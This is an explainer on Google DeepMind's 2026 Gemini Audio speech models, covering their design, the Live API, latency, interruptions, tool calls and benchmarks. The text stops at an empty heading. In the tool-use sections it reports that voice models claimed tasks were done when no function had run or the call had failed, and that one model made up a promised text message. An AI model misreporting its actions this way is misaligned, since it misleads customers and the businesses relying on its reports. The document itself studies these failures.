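# Gemini Audio: Google DeepMind's speech models in late 2026

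## What Gemini Audio is and how speech models work

Gemini Audio is a group of speech models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, and is part of Google's wider Gemini family of AI models. Between them, the models hold spoken conversations, translate and transcribe speech, and read text aloud. People use them in products such as the Gemini app and Google Translate, and developers use them to build telephone agents and other voice software. Google released the eight models below between June and December 2026.

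| Released in 2026 | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Translates speech into speech while the speaker is still talking, in more than 70 languages |
| 26 August | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Turns speech into text in more than 85 languages |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live | Holds spoken conversations with little delay |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Holds spoken conversations with more reasoning in the background |
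| 23 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | Reads scripts aloud in 130 languages, with detailed control over the performance |
| 23 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | Reads scripts aloud in 101 languages, faster and at lower cost |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live | Succeeds 3.8 Live in spoken conversation |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Succeeds 3.5 Live Translate in speech translation |

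Google DeepMind added models to the family one task at a time, starting with translation. The original model card (a short document in which a developer describes a model and its limits), *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate)* (2026), covers only the translator. The August transcription model replaced an older Google system, Chirp 3, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026). Three weeks later, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) announced two conversational models in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. The next two models have "TTS" in their names, which stands for text-to-speech, the generation of spoken audio from a written script. In *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, Rechis and Cowen (2026) called them Google's most expressive audio models yet.

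Li and Crew (2026) presented the two December models in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* (2026) that Gemini 4 Live can also, with the user's permission, follow a camera or a shared screen and speak when the picture changes.

The version numbers do not reliably show which models are newer. Google released 3.5 Transcribe after it had released Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 models for other purposes.

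Gemini Audio does not include Lyria, DeepMind's music model, which Google lists for developers under a separate heading. Gemini models can still work with Lyria. At a conference in April 2026, Thor Schaeff, who works on developer tools at Google DeepMind, demonstrated a fictional radio station in which a Gemini model chatted with the caller about a song request and then passed the request to Lyria. AI Engineer's *From Audio Understanding to a Voice-Driven Jukebox* (2026) is a written account of the talk.

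### The November date and the earlier models

Google appears to have released no speech model in November 2026, although Gemini Audio is sometimes described as a launch from that month. One version of Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Audio*, presents Gemini 2.5 speech models from 2025. Google did release Gemini 4 Carbon to developers and consumers on 10 November, but it is a general-purpose model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

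Google DeepMind's dated index, *Model cards*, has only one November entry, for the video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, and its newest speech entry is from 24 September. The index is incomplete for November, since it also lacks Gemini 4 Carbon. However, McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, named September's 3.8 Live as the model that 4 Live succeeded, so another conversational model is unlikely to have come out between them. Google may still have quietly updated one of the other models.

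The name "Gemini Audio" was in use before November. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026), published on 15 September, had the page title "New Gemini Audio models for developers", and a Google post from December 2025 had a Gemini Audio logo at the top.

The models descend from Gemini 2.5. In June 2025, *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* (Bapna and Sainath, 2025) presented a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could converse in more than 24 languages, respond to the speaker's tone of voice and ignore background talk. *Gemini API I/O updates*, from Google's 2025 developer conference, offered a separate thinking model for harder questions, much as 3.8 Live has a separate Extended Thinking model.

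*Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* (Xu and Sainath), the post with the logo, announced an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which Google put into Gemini Live and Search Live. It also announced a beta test of live speech translation through headphones, which began on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India. Translation was then a feature of the Google Translate app. Google had promised it to developers for 2026, and released it to them that June as 3.5 Live Translate.

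Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came between the two. Google DeepMind (2026) published its model card on 26 March. The model moved live conversation onto the newer Gemini 3 Pro and accepted audio, images, video and text. By October Google had marked it as "legacy" in its list for developers and recommended 3.8 Live instead.

### One request, two designs

The older design for a voice assistant is a cascade, in which one system transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes a reply, and a third system reads the reply aloud. A native audio model takes in sound and produces sound itself, without a separate transcriber or speech generator.

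Suppose a customer phones a shop about a parcel, sighs, and says: "Great, late again. Can you bring it Thursday? Um, no, Friday."

In a cascade, software has to detect when the customer has finished speaking, and it could easily mistake the pause after "Thursday" for the end. The transcriber turns the recording into text for the text model. The text model then makes a function call, a structured request to outside software, in this case to change the delivery date in the shop's records. Once the change has gone through, the model writes "Your parcel will arrive on Friday", and the speech generator reads it aloud in the voice the shop has chosen.

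The first step, transcription, loses the sigh and the sour tone of "great", so the text model has to infer the annoyance from "late again". Some transcribers drop such signals on purpose. Android Authority noted that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can remove "ums" and "ahs", which makes a memo cleaner but also erases the customer's hesitation. The speech generator never receives the customer's voice, so it cannot adapt its tone unless the text model sends an instruction along with the words. Errors also carry over to later steps. If the transcriber misses "no, Friday", the text model books Thursday because it has no recording to check.

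A cascade also tends to add delay. If the three systems took 300, 500 and 200 milliseconds (invented figures) and each waited for the one before, the customer would wait one second for a reply. Engineers can shorten the wait by overlapping the stages, so that transcription runs while the customer is still speaking and the voice starts on the first sentence of the reply while the text model writes the second. A native model has fewer handovers but isn't necessarily fast. Both 3.8 Live and 4 Live are native audio models, yet in Google's tests, as reported by 凤凰网, 3.8 Live took over a second to respond and 4 Live took 0.39 seconds.

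The native model receives the customer's recording with the sigh and intonation intact. It can make the same function call, and then it generates the spoken answer directly, so the customer's annoyance can affect how the reply sounds as well as its wording. For Bapna and Sainath, this was the purpose of the design, because tone, accent and laughter carry meaning in conversation.

A model that has access to a speaker's tone can still misread it. In his April talk, Schaeff gave Gemini 3 Flash a recording of himself and asked for a transcript with each passage labelled happy, sad, angry or neutral. The model labelled his German "happy", though by his account it normally came out as "angry", and it got his Japanese greeting wrong. This is only indirect evidence about live conversation, because the model was analysing a recording and producing text. The test does suggest that a cascade could also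 carry some tone by passing such labels along with the words, though four labels convey much less than the voice itself.

The cascade keeps a text record between stages. The shop can store the exact words that the text model received, block a bad reply before the customer hears it, and trace a wrong booking to the stage that caused it. It can also replace the transcriber without changing the other stages. A native model usually supplies a transcript too, but AI Engineer notes that this transcript can be an output without being the representation that drives the conversation. If the model books Thursday and its transcript reads "Friday", the transcript does not show where the mistake arose. The function call still leaves a written record, so the shop can at least see which command the model sent.

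Google supplies parts for both designs. It recommends 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS for "real-time voice agent cascades" and suggests 3.5 Transcribe for conversational agents, among other uses. The older design may still be the better choice for a business that has to keep records of its calls or already has a text model it trusts.

### How sound becomes tokens

Language models process tokens, small units of data that they represent as lists of numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, but sound doesn't come already divided into units like these.

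Speech reaches the computer as samples, which are measurements of the sound wave at regular intervals. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* specifies 16-bit samples, at 16,000 a second for incoming audio and 24,000 for outgoing audio. The Live API is Google's programming interface for continuous, two-way audio and video sessions. At the incoming rate, three seconds of speech make 48,000 numbers, while the same words as text might take a dozen tokens. Feeding in the samples one at a time would waste a lot of computation, because most language models are transformers, which compare each token with the others in the sequence. In a standard transformer, the computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length.

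So the system condenses the sound first. Google's openly downloadable Gemma models illustrate two ways to do this. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, most Gemma 4 models that accept audio pass it through an encoder, a separate network of about 300 million parameters, before the language model receives it. Such encoders commonly start from a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, and compress it into a shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers).

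The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder. Instead, as the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* explains, it takes in raw chunks of sound 40 milliseconds long. At 16,000 samples a second, a chunk holds 640 samples. Call them the vector x. The model multiplies x by a matrix W, whose values it learned in training, to get a new vector:

e = Wx

This vector has the same length as the vector for a text token, so the model can process sound and words in a single sequence. Each chunk becomes one vector, which makes 25 a second, so the three-second sentence shrinks from 48,000 numbers to 75 tokens. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists an input limit of 131,072 tokens for that model, which would hold about 87 minutes of sound at Gemma's rate, though Gemini may use a different rate.

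To produce speech, a model has to go the other way. Many published systems rely on a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress sound into whole numbers and rebuild it from them. The codec summarises a short slice of sound as a vector z and looks up the closest entry in a learned table of vectors c₁, c₂, … The position of that entry,

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖,

becomes the token. A single entry is only a rough match, so many codecs subtract it from z, look up the remainder in a second table, and repeat. With eight tables of 1,024 entries (10 bits per choice) and 25 slices a second, speech needs 25 × 8 × 10 = 2,000 bits a second. Raw audio at 24,000 samples a second needs 384,000.

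The language model learns to predict these numbers one after another, much as it predicts words, and the codec turns them back into a sound wave. A model built this way can start speaking once it has generated the first slices of its answer.

### What Google has disclosed

The codec method is known from speech models in general, and Gemini may or may not use it. Google's model cards give much less detail. The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), lists each model's inputs and outputs, gives token limits and names Gemini 3 Pro as the base. It refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for the architecture.

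That document describes a "sparse mixture-of-experts" transformer with native multimodal support. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can be very large while using a fraction of its parameters at each step. "Native multimodal" means the model handles text, images, audio and video itself.

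Gemini 3 Pro, however, accepts audio but produces only text. Its architecture can explain how the speech models take in audio, but not how they produce it. The August card calls speech an "additional output" of Gemini without describing the mechanism. It also doesn't say whether the translator generates text internally before or alongside the speech, as some speech models do. The answer would affect how much anyone can rely on a transcript as a record of what the model did.

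The newest models seem to share a foundation. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a software directory entry summarising Google's model card, lists Gemini 3 Pro as the main base of 4 Live, with some abilities from Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A directory entry is a weak source for a technical claim, but the knowledge cutoff it reports, January 2025, matches the one on the August card. If the entry is right, the move from 3.8 to 4 was less of a fresh start than readers might expect from the version number.

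## How a live conversation with Gemini 4 Live works

Suppose the shop with the late parcel now answers its calls with Gemini 4 Live. Each call runs through the Live API, and Google's developer guides explain most of the steps. Google Cloud's guides cover models only up to 3.8 Live, but 4 Live uses the same interface, so the limits and settings they list probably apply to it too.

### Opening the stream

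Software usually sends a language model one complete message and waits for the answer. The Live API instead uses a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open and carries data in both directions at once. According to gemini-ex's *Live API Guide*, written for Elixir programmers, software such as the shop's can send text, sound or video continuously while speech, text and function calls come back.

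The first message sets up the session by specifying the model and the voice. It can also include a system instruction (standing orders such as "You answer delivery questions for a shop") and a list of tools. According to Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions*, the conversational models answer only in audio, and a request for text output returns an error. The shop can ask for transcripts of both sides. It can also name the expected language, which helps the transcriber with very short utterances such as "no", a word in English, Spanish and Italian.

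After that, the software streams the call's audio. The Live API turns each second into 25 tokens, the same rate as Google's Gemma model.

### Detecting the end of a turn

When the customer asks for Thursday, hesitates and switches to Friday, the system has to determine when the request is over. By default, Google's servers do this with voice activity detection, software that separates speech from other sound and detects when the speech starts and stops.

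Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for building voice agents, lets developers adjust the speech detector's four main settings. Two control how readily the detector registers the start and end of speech. A third, prefix padding, sets how much speech it must detect before treating the sound as a new turn. The fourth sets how long a silence must last to end a turn.

If the customer pauses for half a second after "Thursday" and the silence setting is 0.3 seconds, the turn ends there and the model may start booking the wrong day. A setting of 0.8 seconds keeps the turn open long enough to include "no, Friday", but then every reply in the call starts at least 0.8 seconds after the customer stops talking. No single setting suits a whole call, because people pause for longer when they read out an order number than when they answer yes or no.

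Developers can take over part of the job of detecting when a user starts and stops speaking. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's developer pages, recorded a "hybrid" option on 5 August 2026. Google's servers detect the start of speech, but the developer's software signals the end, so the server doesn't have to wait through a silence before responding. This would suit an app with a button that the user holds down while talking. A developer can also switch off automatic detection and mark both ends of each turn.

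Some speech isn't meant for the model, as when the customer turns away to tell a child to wait. The Live API has a setting for this called proactive audio. Google Cloud says that when the setting is on, the model responds only to speech directed at the device.

### The 0.39-second claim

Time to first audio is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the reply. LLM Reference's *TTFA*, an entry in an online guide to AI measurements, puts the natural gap between human speakers at about 0.2 seconds. Gemini 4 Live comes much closer to this than 3.8 Live did, with an average of 0.39 seconds according to Google. The average for 3.8 Live was 1.18 seconds, according to the Chinese news portal Sina in *谷歌上新Gemini 4 Live* (2026).

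A shop may not get the same result. If Google's test relied on silence to detect the end of speech, the silence setting must have been shorter than 0.39 seconds, which would cut off many people mid-thought. A shop that sets it to 0.8 seconds to avoid interrupting hesitant callers loses most of the gain. The caller's network connection also adds some delay.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in August that people generally preferred voice systems with a shorter time to first audio. It measured an average of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, the same as Google did, but 95% of the answers began with an opener such as "Let me...".

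The clock for time to first audio stops at the first sound, whether or not that sound tells the caller anything. The caller gets the substance when the opener is over and the answer is ready, whichever comes later:

time to substance = max(time to first audio + length of opener, time until the answer is ready)

If 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds and takes 1.2 seconds to say "Let me check that for you", the customer waits at least 1.59 seconds for the first useful word. A model that took 1.18 seconds to start but went straight to "Friday is fine" would give the answer at least 0.41 seconds sooner. Any opener longer than 0.79 seconds would cancel 4 Live's lead over such a model.

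3.8 Live may also have used openers before its answers, though. If they were the same length, 4 Live would keep its advantage in reaching the substance whenever the answer was ready in time. Tech Dev Notes recorded that in September, Google's developer pages for 3.8 Live Extended Thinking described "conversational fillers", so Google has deliberately used the technique in at least one earlier model.

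Openers help most when the answer takes a while. If the shop's database needs three seconds to return the delivery slots, no model can give the answer sooner. With the opener, the customer hears a voice almost at once and then waits through 1.4 seconds of silence, rather than a full three seconds in which some callers would wonder whether the line had gone dead.

A prompt, fluent reply can also hide a failure. In Artificial Analysis's August results, people liked the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to its minimal thinking level, best overall, yet it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. In some conversations, the model sounded as though it had carried out the request when the final tool call had failed.

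The 0.39-second figure is more certain than the thinking level used to get it. The level matters because more reasoning usually delays the reply. In June, Artificial Analysis measured 2.98 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high thinking level, while Aigazine, a weaker source, reported 0.96 seconds at the minimal level.

AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026) reports that 4 Live's benchmark score of 79.6% was measured at the highest level, but doesn't give the level for the delay. McNeal reported both numbers together when describing Google's comparison of speed and reasoning quality, which suggests that both were measured at the highest level. That is plausible for a model that can start talking while its tools run in the background, and it would help explain why openers are so common. But Google may have measured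 the delay at a lower level, in which case a developer could not count on getting the best speed and the best score at once.

### Interruptions

The model starts to say, "Your parcel will arrive on Friday, between nine and noon." After "Friday", the customer interrupts with, "Sorry, can you leave it with a neighbour?"

Developers call this barge-in. The server detects the new speech, stops generating the old reply and notifies the shop's software, which then has to stop playback and discard any sound it has received but not yet played. There can be several seconds of unplayed sound, because the model can generate speech faster than it plays. Google's *Session management with Live API* describes a separate message that the Live API sends when the model finishes generating. This message can arrive while the caller is still hearing the middle of a sentence.

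The programmer Simon Willison described a browser demo of the Live API that displays the conversation as text. While the model was reciting facts about a bird, the user asked for different ones. The demo marked the unfinished reply as "Interrupted", and the model gave new facts. According to a note under the conversation, transcripts may include speech that was cut off before playback.

The shop's transcript may include the delivery window, "between nine and noon", even though the customer never heard it, so the transcript isn't reliable proof of what the customer was told. The model's own record of the conversation could have the same flaw. If so, the model might not repeat the time, because its record would show that it already had given it. A developer could have the model confirm the important details at the end of the call.

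A cough, a television or the model's own voice from a loudspeaker can be mistaken for a new turn and stop the reply. Lowering the start sensitivity makes these false interruptions rarer, but a quiet "wait" may then fail to stop the model.

### What the session keeps in memory

Everything in the conversation goes into the model's context window, the tokens it can use at one time. The Live API limits this window to 128,000 tokens. By default, Google Cloud limits a session to 15 minutes with audio alone and two minutes with audio and video.

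The size of the context window doesn't fully explain these limits. Sound uses 25 tokens a second, so 128,000 tokens would hold about 85 minutes of it. Video adds 258 tokens a second, so sound and video together would fill the window in about seven and a half minutes. The two-minute limit is much closer to the 113 seconds of video and sound that a 32,000-token window would hold. Google may have set the limits for earlier models with smaller context windows and never raised them.

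Google may not enforce the 15 minutes strictly either. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer using a Gemini 2.5 model reported calls of 27 and 51 minutes without special memory settings. Those lengths came from the logs of the service that carried the calls. The software could have reconnected to Gemini partway through, so no single session may have lasted that long.

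For longer calls, developers can turn on context window compression. When the conversation reaches a chosen size, the server removes or summarises the oldest turns to bring it down to a smaller target size. The session can then continue indefinitely, but the model loses details from early in the call.

Google Cloud's sample code starts compression at 10,000 tokens and sets a target of 512 tokens. In an audio-only conversation, the model would keep everything for the first six minutes and 40 seconds, then discard all but roughly the last 20 seconds. If the customer gave an order number at the start, the model would probably have to ask for it again. A shop could avoid this by setting a larger target or storing the order number in its own software.

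Each connection has a separate limit of about ten minutes. The server sends a warning 60 seconds before the connection closes. If the shop has turned on session resumption, its software can then open a new connection and send a code that restores the conversation, and the customer may not notice. The same method helps when a phone switches from Wi-Fi to a mobile network.

Some of the customer's words may get lost during the switch. In "transparent mode", the server reports the last message it included in the saved conversation, so the shop's software can resend any messages after that one.

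Google's guides give different deadlines for reconnecting to a session. The Gemini API guide gives two hours. The Google Cloud guide gives 24 hours in one paragraph, but according to another, the server typically discards the session after about ten minutes. It is safest for developers to plan for the shortest.

Resumption is off by default, and turning it on reduces privacy. To restore a conversation, Google has to store its text, sound, video and replies, for up to 24 hours on Google Cloud. A business can encrypt this data with its own key, but only in Google's US and EU regions.

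With 3.8 Live, the shop's software can also replace the system instruction during a call, for example to have the model continue in Spanish. It can swap the list of tools in the same way when the conversation moves from deliveries to refunds.

### Proactive video

Proactive video lets Gemini 4 Live speak first when the picture changes. With earlier Gemini Live models, a user could point a phone at a washing machine and ask what the flashing light meant, but the model normally waited for the question. Sina reported that Google offers proactive video to developers as a preview.

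Proactive audio keeps the model quiet when people are talking to someone else, while proactive video has it speak when nobody has asked anything.

The feature could be especially useful to people who can't see the change for themselves. Aira, an app that assists blind and low-vision people, is trying out a prototype that uses Gemini 4 Live to describe the user's surroundings. With an ordinary voice assistant, a blind user has to guess when there is something worth asking about. An assistant that speaks up unprompted removes some of that guesswork.

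The Live API's low video frame rate limits what such an app can do safely. The documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, specifies one frame a second and warns that this makes the API unsuitable for fast-changing video such as high-speed sport. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 14 metres between two frames, and more time passes while the model responds and the user listens. Unless 4 Live samples video faster than the documented rate, it is better suited to reporting that a shop is open or a queue has moved than to warning of traffic.

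Silence is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing has changed, that the model treated a change as unimportant, or that it missed one. If developers make the model speak more often, users get more needless interruptions, which are a particular nuisance for people who rely on hearing to get around.

Long sessions need compression as well, because video uses up the context window about ten times as fast as sound. An app that describes a half-hour walk would have to drop or summarise the early part before the walk ended.

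### Visual answers and avatars

In Search Live, the part of Google Search that lets people talk through a question, Gemini 4 Live will also produce what McNeal called "glanceable visual responses" in real time alongside its spoken answer. These suit information that is tedious to listen to and hard to remember, such as a comparison of five train times, which is quicker to read in a small table. Google is introducing the feature worldwide over the coming weeks, according to AlternativeTo.

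With Live Avatar, a separate feature for businesses, the model also returns video of a human-like figure whose movements match the speech. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars* that customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for companies, could use it for online support.

Google's suggested uses include a "branded corporate ambassador" on a company's website. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* says the ambassador should be based on an employee who has authorised the use of their likeness, or on a paid performer who has signed a release.

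Google Cloud lists Live Avatar only for 3.8 Live, so the 0.39-second figure doesn't apply to Live Avatar. Avatar calls count towards the same limit on simultaneous sessions as voice calls, so a business that adds an avatar to its support line may have to ask Google for more capacity.

### What changed from 3.8 Live

Speed is the clearest change for developers, but users of the Gemini app may notice a different speedup from the threefold one Google reports. Google compared Gemini 4 Live with the standard 3.8 Live, while the app's voice mode had been running on Extended Thinking, a slower version, as Abner Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*. The change for app users could be larger or smaller.

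The app also gained voices with local accents from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. These voices are not evidence that the model understands callers with those accents better than 3.8 Live did. Developers got more than 2,000 preset voices, up from the 30 that Google Cloud lists for earlier models.

There is no sign of a major change in supported languages. Google Cloud's page lists 24 for the Live API, while Google's Firebase page lists those 24 and another 55 for the Gemini 3 generation, including Mandarin, Persian and Swahili. A business that needs one of the 55 should test it first, because being listed is little evidence of quality.

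Google also did not announce a specific improvement in how Gemini 4 Live handles noise. The automatic echo reduction it introduced the same day is a feature of the translation model. For a noisy shop floor, developers still have two older tools, the sensitivity settings and proactive audio.

Reviewers published few hands-on tests of Gemini 4 Live in the three days after its release. Willison's demo shows that interruption works in the Live API, but it did not test the new model in a noisy room or with hesitant speakers. Artificial Analysis's measurements are the best independent evidence so far, but they cover the start of the reply much better than how the model handles pauses, accents and background speech.

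## How the models reason and use tools during a call

A voice agent acts during a call through function calls, which the developer's software carries out. The shop's model cannot open the order database or move money itself. It can only request functions that the shop has made available, so without a refund function, it can promise a caller a refund that it has no way to issue.

### A product return, step by step

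Suppose the parcel arrives on Friday, the kettle inside leaks, and the customer phones the shop to return it.

Before the shop takes any calls, its developer declares the functions. Each declaration gives a name, a description of when to use the function, and the arguments (pieces of information) it needs. Two functions would cover a simple return:

- `find_order(order_number)` looks up what the customer bought and when it arrived.
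- `create_return(order_number, item, refund_to)` opens a return and emails a postage label.

The customer says, "The kettle I bought leaks and I'd like my money back. It's order B4150." The model receives this as sound, matches the request to a function and outputs a call:

`find_order(order_number = "B4150")`

The shop's software runs the search and sends back the details of one kettle, which cost £35 and was delivered on Friday. The model turns this into a spoken reply: "I can see the kettle, for £35. Shall I refund the card you paid with?"

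Nothing in the shop's records has changed yet. If the customer agrees, the model outputs a call that does change them:

`create_return(order_number = "B4150", item = "kettle", refund_to = "original card")`

The software opens the return and reports success, and the model tells the customer that the label is on its way.

A developer has to check where each spoken detail comes from. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives an example in which the software returns only the status "booked" for a plane ticket, but the model tells the customer to expect a text message within five minutes. Unless the system instruction or another source mentions that message, the model has made it up.

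### Where the return can go wrong

The customer might say "B forty-one fifty" and the model might write B4115. If no such order exists, the search fails and the model can ask again, but if B4115 belongs to someone else who bought a kettle, the shop may refund the wrong person. The model can read the number back before using it, and the shop's software can reject orders that don't match the caller's name or phone number.

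Small error rates add up over a long code. If a model gets each character right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets an entire eight-character code right 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*, a product page for the 3.8 models, says they reliably handle phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses but gives no error rate.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of this skill called τ-Entity, in which the model phones a simulated customer to collect one missing value, such as a name, a code or a medication. The model attempts each of 200 tasks once on a normal line, once with heavy line noise and once with heavy speech effects. It passes a task only if it gets the value right all three times. A model that was right 90% of the time in each condition would pass about 73% of tasks if its errors were independent.

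Voice models can fail a call by reasoning badly as well as by mishearing the caller. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) examined 91 failed calls between simulated customers and voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. They attributed 77 of the failures to the voice model and the rest to the simulated customer. The 77 included 29 logic errors, 26 transcription errors and 12 hallucinations, in which the model made something up. The models often misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out, which stopped the call at the identity check. The researchers chose tasks that text models could complete, so these proportions don't describe voice failures in general. The Google model they tested was a Gemini 2.5 model, several versions behind 4 Live.

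In one call, the model said it had updated the customer's shipping address, but it hadn't called any function. OpenAI warns developers in *voice agent evaluation* that a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove the software completed the task. The shop can guard against false confirmations by sending the confirmation email from its own database, so a customer who receives no email has reason to call back.

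The model may also act too early, issuing a refund when the customer only asked whether one was possible or murmured "mm-hmm" halfway through the model's question. An instruction to confirm every refund makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. For costly actions, the shop can put the check in its own software, for example by texting the customer a link to approve the refund. Lookups don't need this check because an unnecessary one does little harm.

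### Talking while tools run

Google Cloud says that function calls through the Live API run in the background by default, while the model continues to listen and speak. If the order search takes five seconds, the model can say "Let me check that", ask what is wrong with the kettle, and give the result when it arrives. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, described such early acknowledgements as a feature of both 3.8 models, and 4 Live uses them in nearly all its answers.

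Earlier Gemini models handled tool calls less consistently. According to a reply in *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on the forum of the developer platform LiveKit, Gemini 2.5 ran tools in the background but sometimes spoke both before and after the result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live avoided this by pausing until the tool had finished. In September, Fortin and Schaeff listed background tool calls among the main features of the 3.8 models.

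Developers can choose what the model does with a result. Google's *Tool use with Live API* describes three settings:

- `INTERRUPT` makes the model break off and report the result at once, which would suit a failed payment.
- `WHEN_IDLE` makes it finish what it is doing first, which would suit the kettle's postage label.
- `SILENT` adds the result to the conversation without an announcement, which would suit the customer's delivery history.

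A developer can also make a function "blocking", so that the model waits for the result before continuing. This would suit `create_return`, since the model should not discuss the refund as settled while the software is still processing it. But blocking does not make the model wait for the customer's approval. Google's guides have differed on the default, so it is safer for developers to set the behaviour explicitly. In December 2025, *Tool use with Live API* described functions as blocking by default, while Google Cloud's guide now describes them as non-blocking by default.

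A customer may change their mind while a tool runs in the background. If they say "Actually, could I have a replacement?" while `create_return` is running, the model can stop talking, but the shop's software may still issue the refund, so the developer needs a way to cancel the refund.

*Joi-Bench-Task*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests this kind of coordination. While the tools are running, a simulated caller asks about progress, changes the priority of requests, withdraws one or adds another. The caller also interrupts the model as it announces a result, to test whether it picks up where it left off. Ray and colleagues' simulation could not test most of this, because its tools returned results instantly.

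### Thinking levels and Extended Thinking

Some requests need more than a lookup. If the customer has thrown away the box and paid for half the kettle with a gift card, the model has to apply the shop's packaging rule, split the refund and work out which steps need approval. "Thinking" means the model generates intermediate reasoning, which makes it less likely to miss a condition but takes time.

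Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, written for text models, describes four thinking levels: minimal, low, medium and high. The levels are relative allowances rather than fixed numbers of tokens, so two questions at the same level can take very different amounts of time. Google notes that minimal doesn't guarantee thinking is off. McNeal reported that developers can adjust the level for 4 Live too.

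In September, Google offered two models. Google DeepMind recommends 3.8 Live for large volumes of calls at low cost, and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking for difficult tasks with several steps. Extended Thinking describes its progress aloud while it reasons, so the caller doesn't wait in silence. In December, Google released 4 Live as a single model with adjustable thinking.

Results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from March 2026 show what a faster reply used to cost. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) gives scores on two tests at both ends of the scale:

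| Test | High thinking | Minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 36.1% | 26.8% |

Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, with 250 of each of four types. The model has to judge whether an argument is valid, work out whether a series of steps leads back to the start, count items in a list, or determine who is telling the truth when people accuse each other of lying. (Google's document describes a test of sound recognition and audio captioning instead, but Artificial Analysis created the test and ran it for Google, so its description is the one to trust.)

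At minimal thinking, 3.1 Flash Live scored 70.5%, getting about 295 questions wrong, compared with 41 at high. The drop is more serious than the 70.5% score may suggest, because three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so random guessing would earn at least 37.5%. Replies took about two seconds longer at high thinking.

Audio MultiChallenge, run by Scale AI, tests longer conversations. The model has to follow instructions, stay consistent, use what the speaker said earlier and handle spoken corrections such as "Thursday, um, no, Friday". More thinking helped here too, but 3.1 Flash Live still failed almost two thirds of the test at the high thinking level. It was much better at reasoning through a clearly stated puzzle than at keeping track of a conversation.

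The same document gives a third result, 90.8% at high thinking on ComplexFuncBench Audio. This test measures whether a model can make a series of travel-booking function calls that depend on one another, such as finding a hotel near an airport it has just looked up. Google made the test by converting the prompts of an existing text test into speech. The December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio scored 71.5%.

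Gemini 4 Live has largely removed the trade-off between accuracy and delay on Big Bench Audio. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists it at 98.3% with a delay of 0.39 seconds, both at the high thinking level. 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 97.7%, a difference of six answers in 1,000 that could easily be chance, and plain 3.8 Live scored 91.7%. The test can no longer separate Google's best models, and because its questions involve no tools, it shows little about whether they can process a customer's return.

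### How τ-Voice 2.0 works

Google's main evidence on tool use comes from τ-Voice 2.0, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, developed the original version with Ray and colleagues by adding speech to an existing text benchmark.

A text model, GPT-5.5, plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants. A speech generator reads its lines aloud in one of two voices. The model under test receives the audio and can call functions that look up and change records in a simulated company system. The 150 tasks are in English and split equally between an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each call can last up to 40 minutes.

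The test mainly checks whether the model left the database or system in the correct state. For the kettle, that would mean one return for the right item and a refund to the right card. A call would fail if the refund went to a gift card, even if the model was friendly, or if the model completed only two of three requested changes. Some tasks also check which actions the model took or what it told the caller.

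The score is the average pass rate across the three industries, and then across three complete runs of the test:

score = ⅓ Σₜ (airlineₜ + retailₜ + telecomₜ) / 3

The model gets one attempt at each task per run. Artificial Analysis repeats a call if the equipment fails or the simulated customer contradicts its own instructions, so these problems should not count against the model.

### Gemini's scores on tool use

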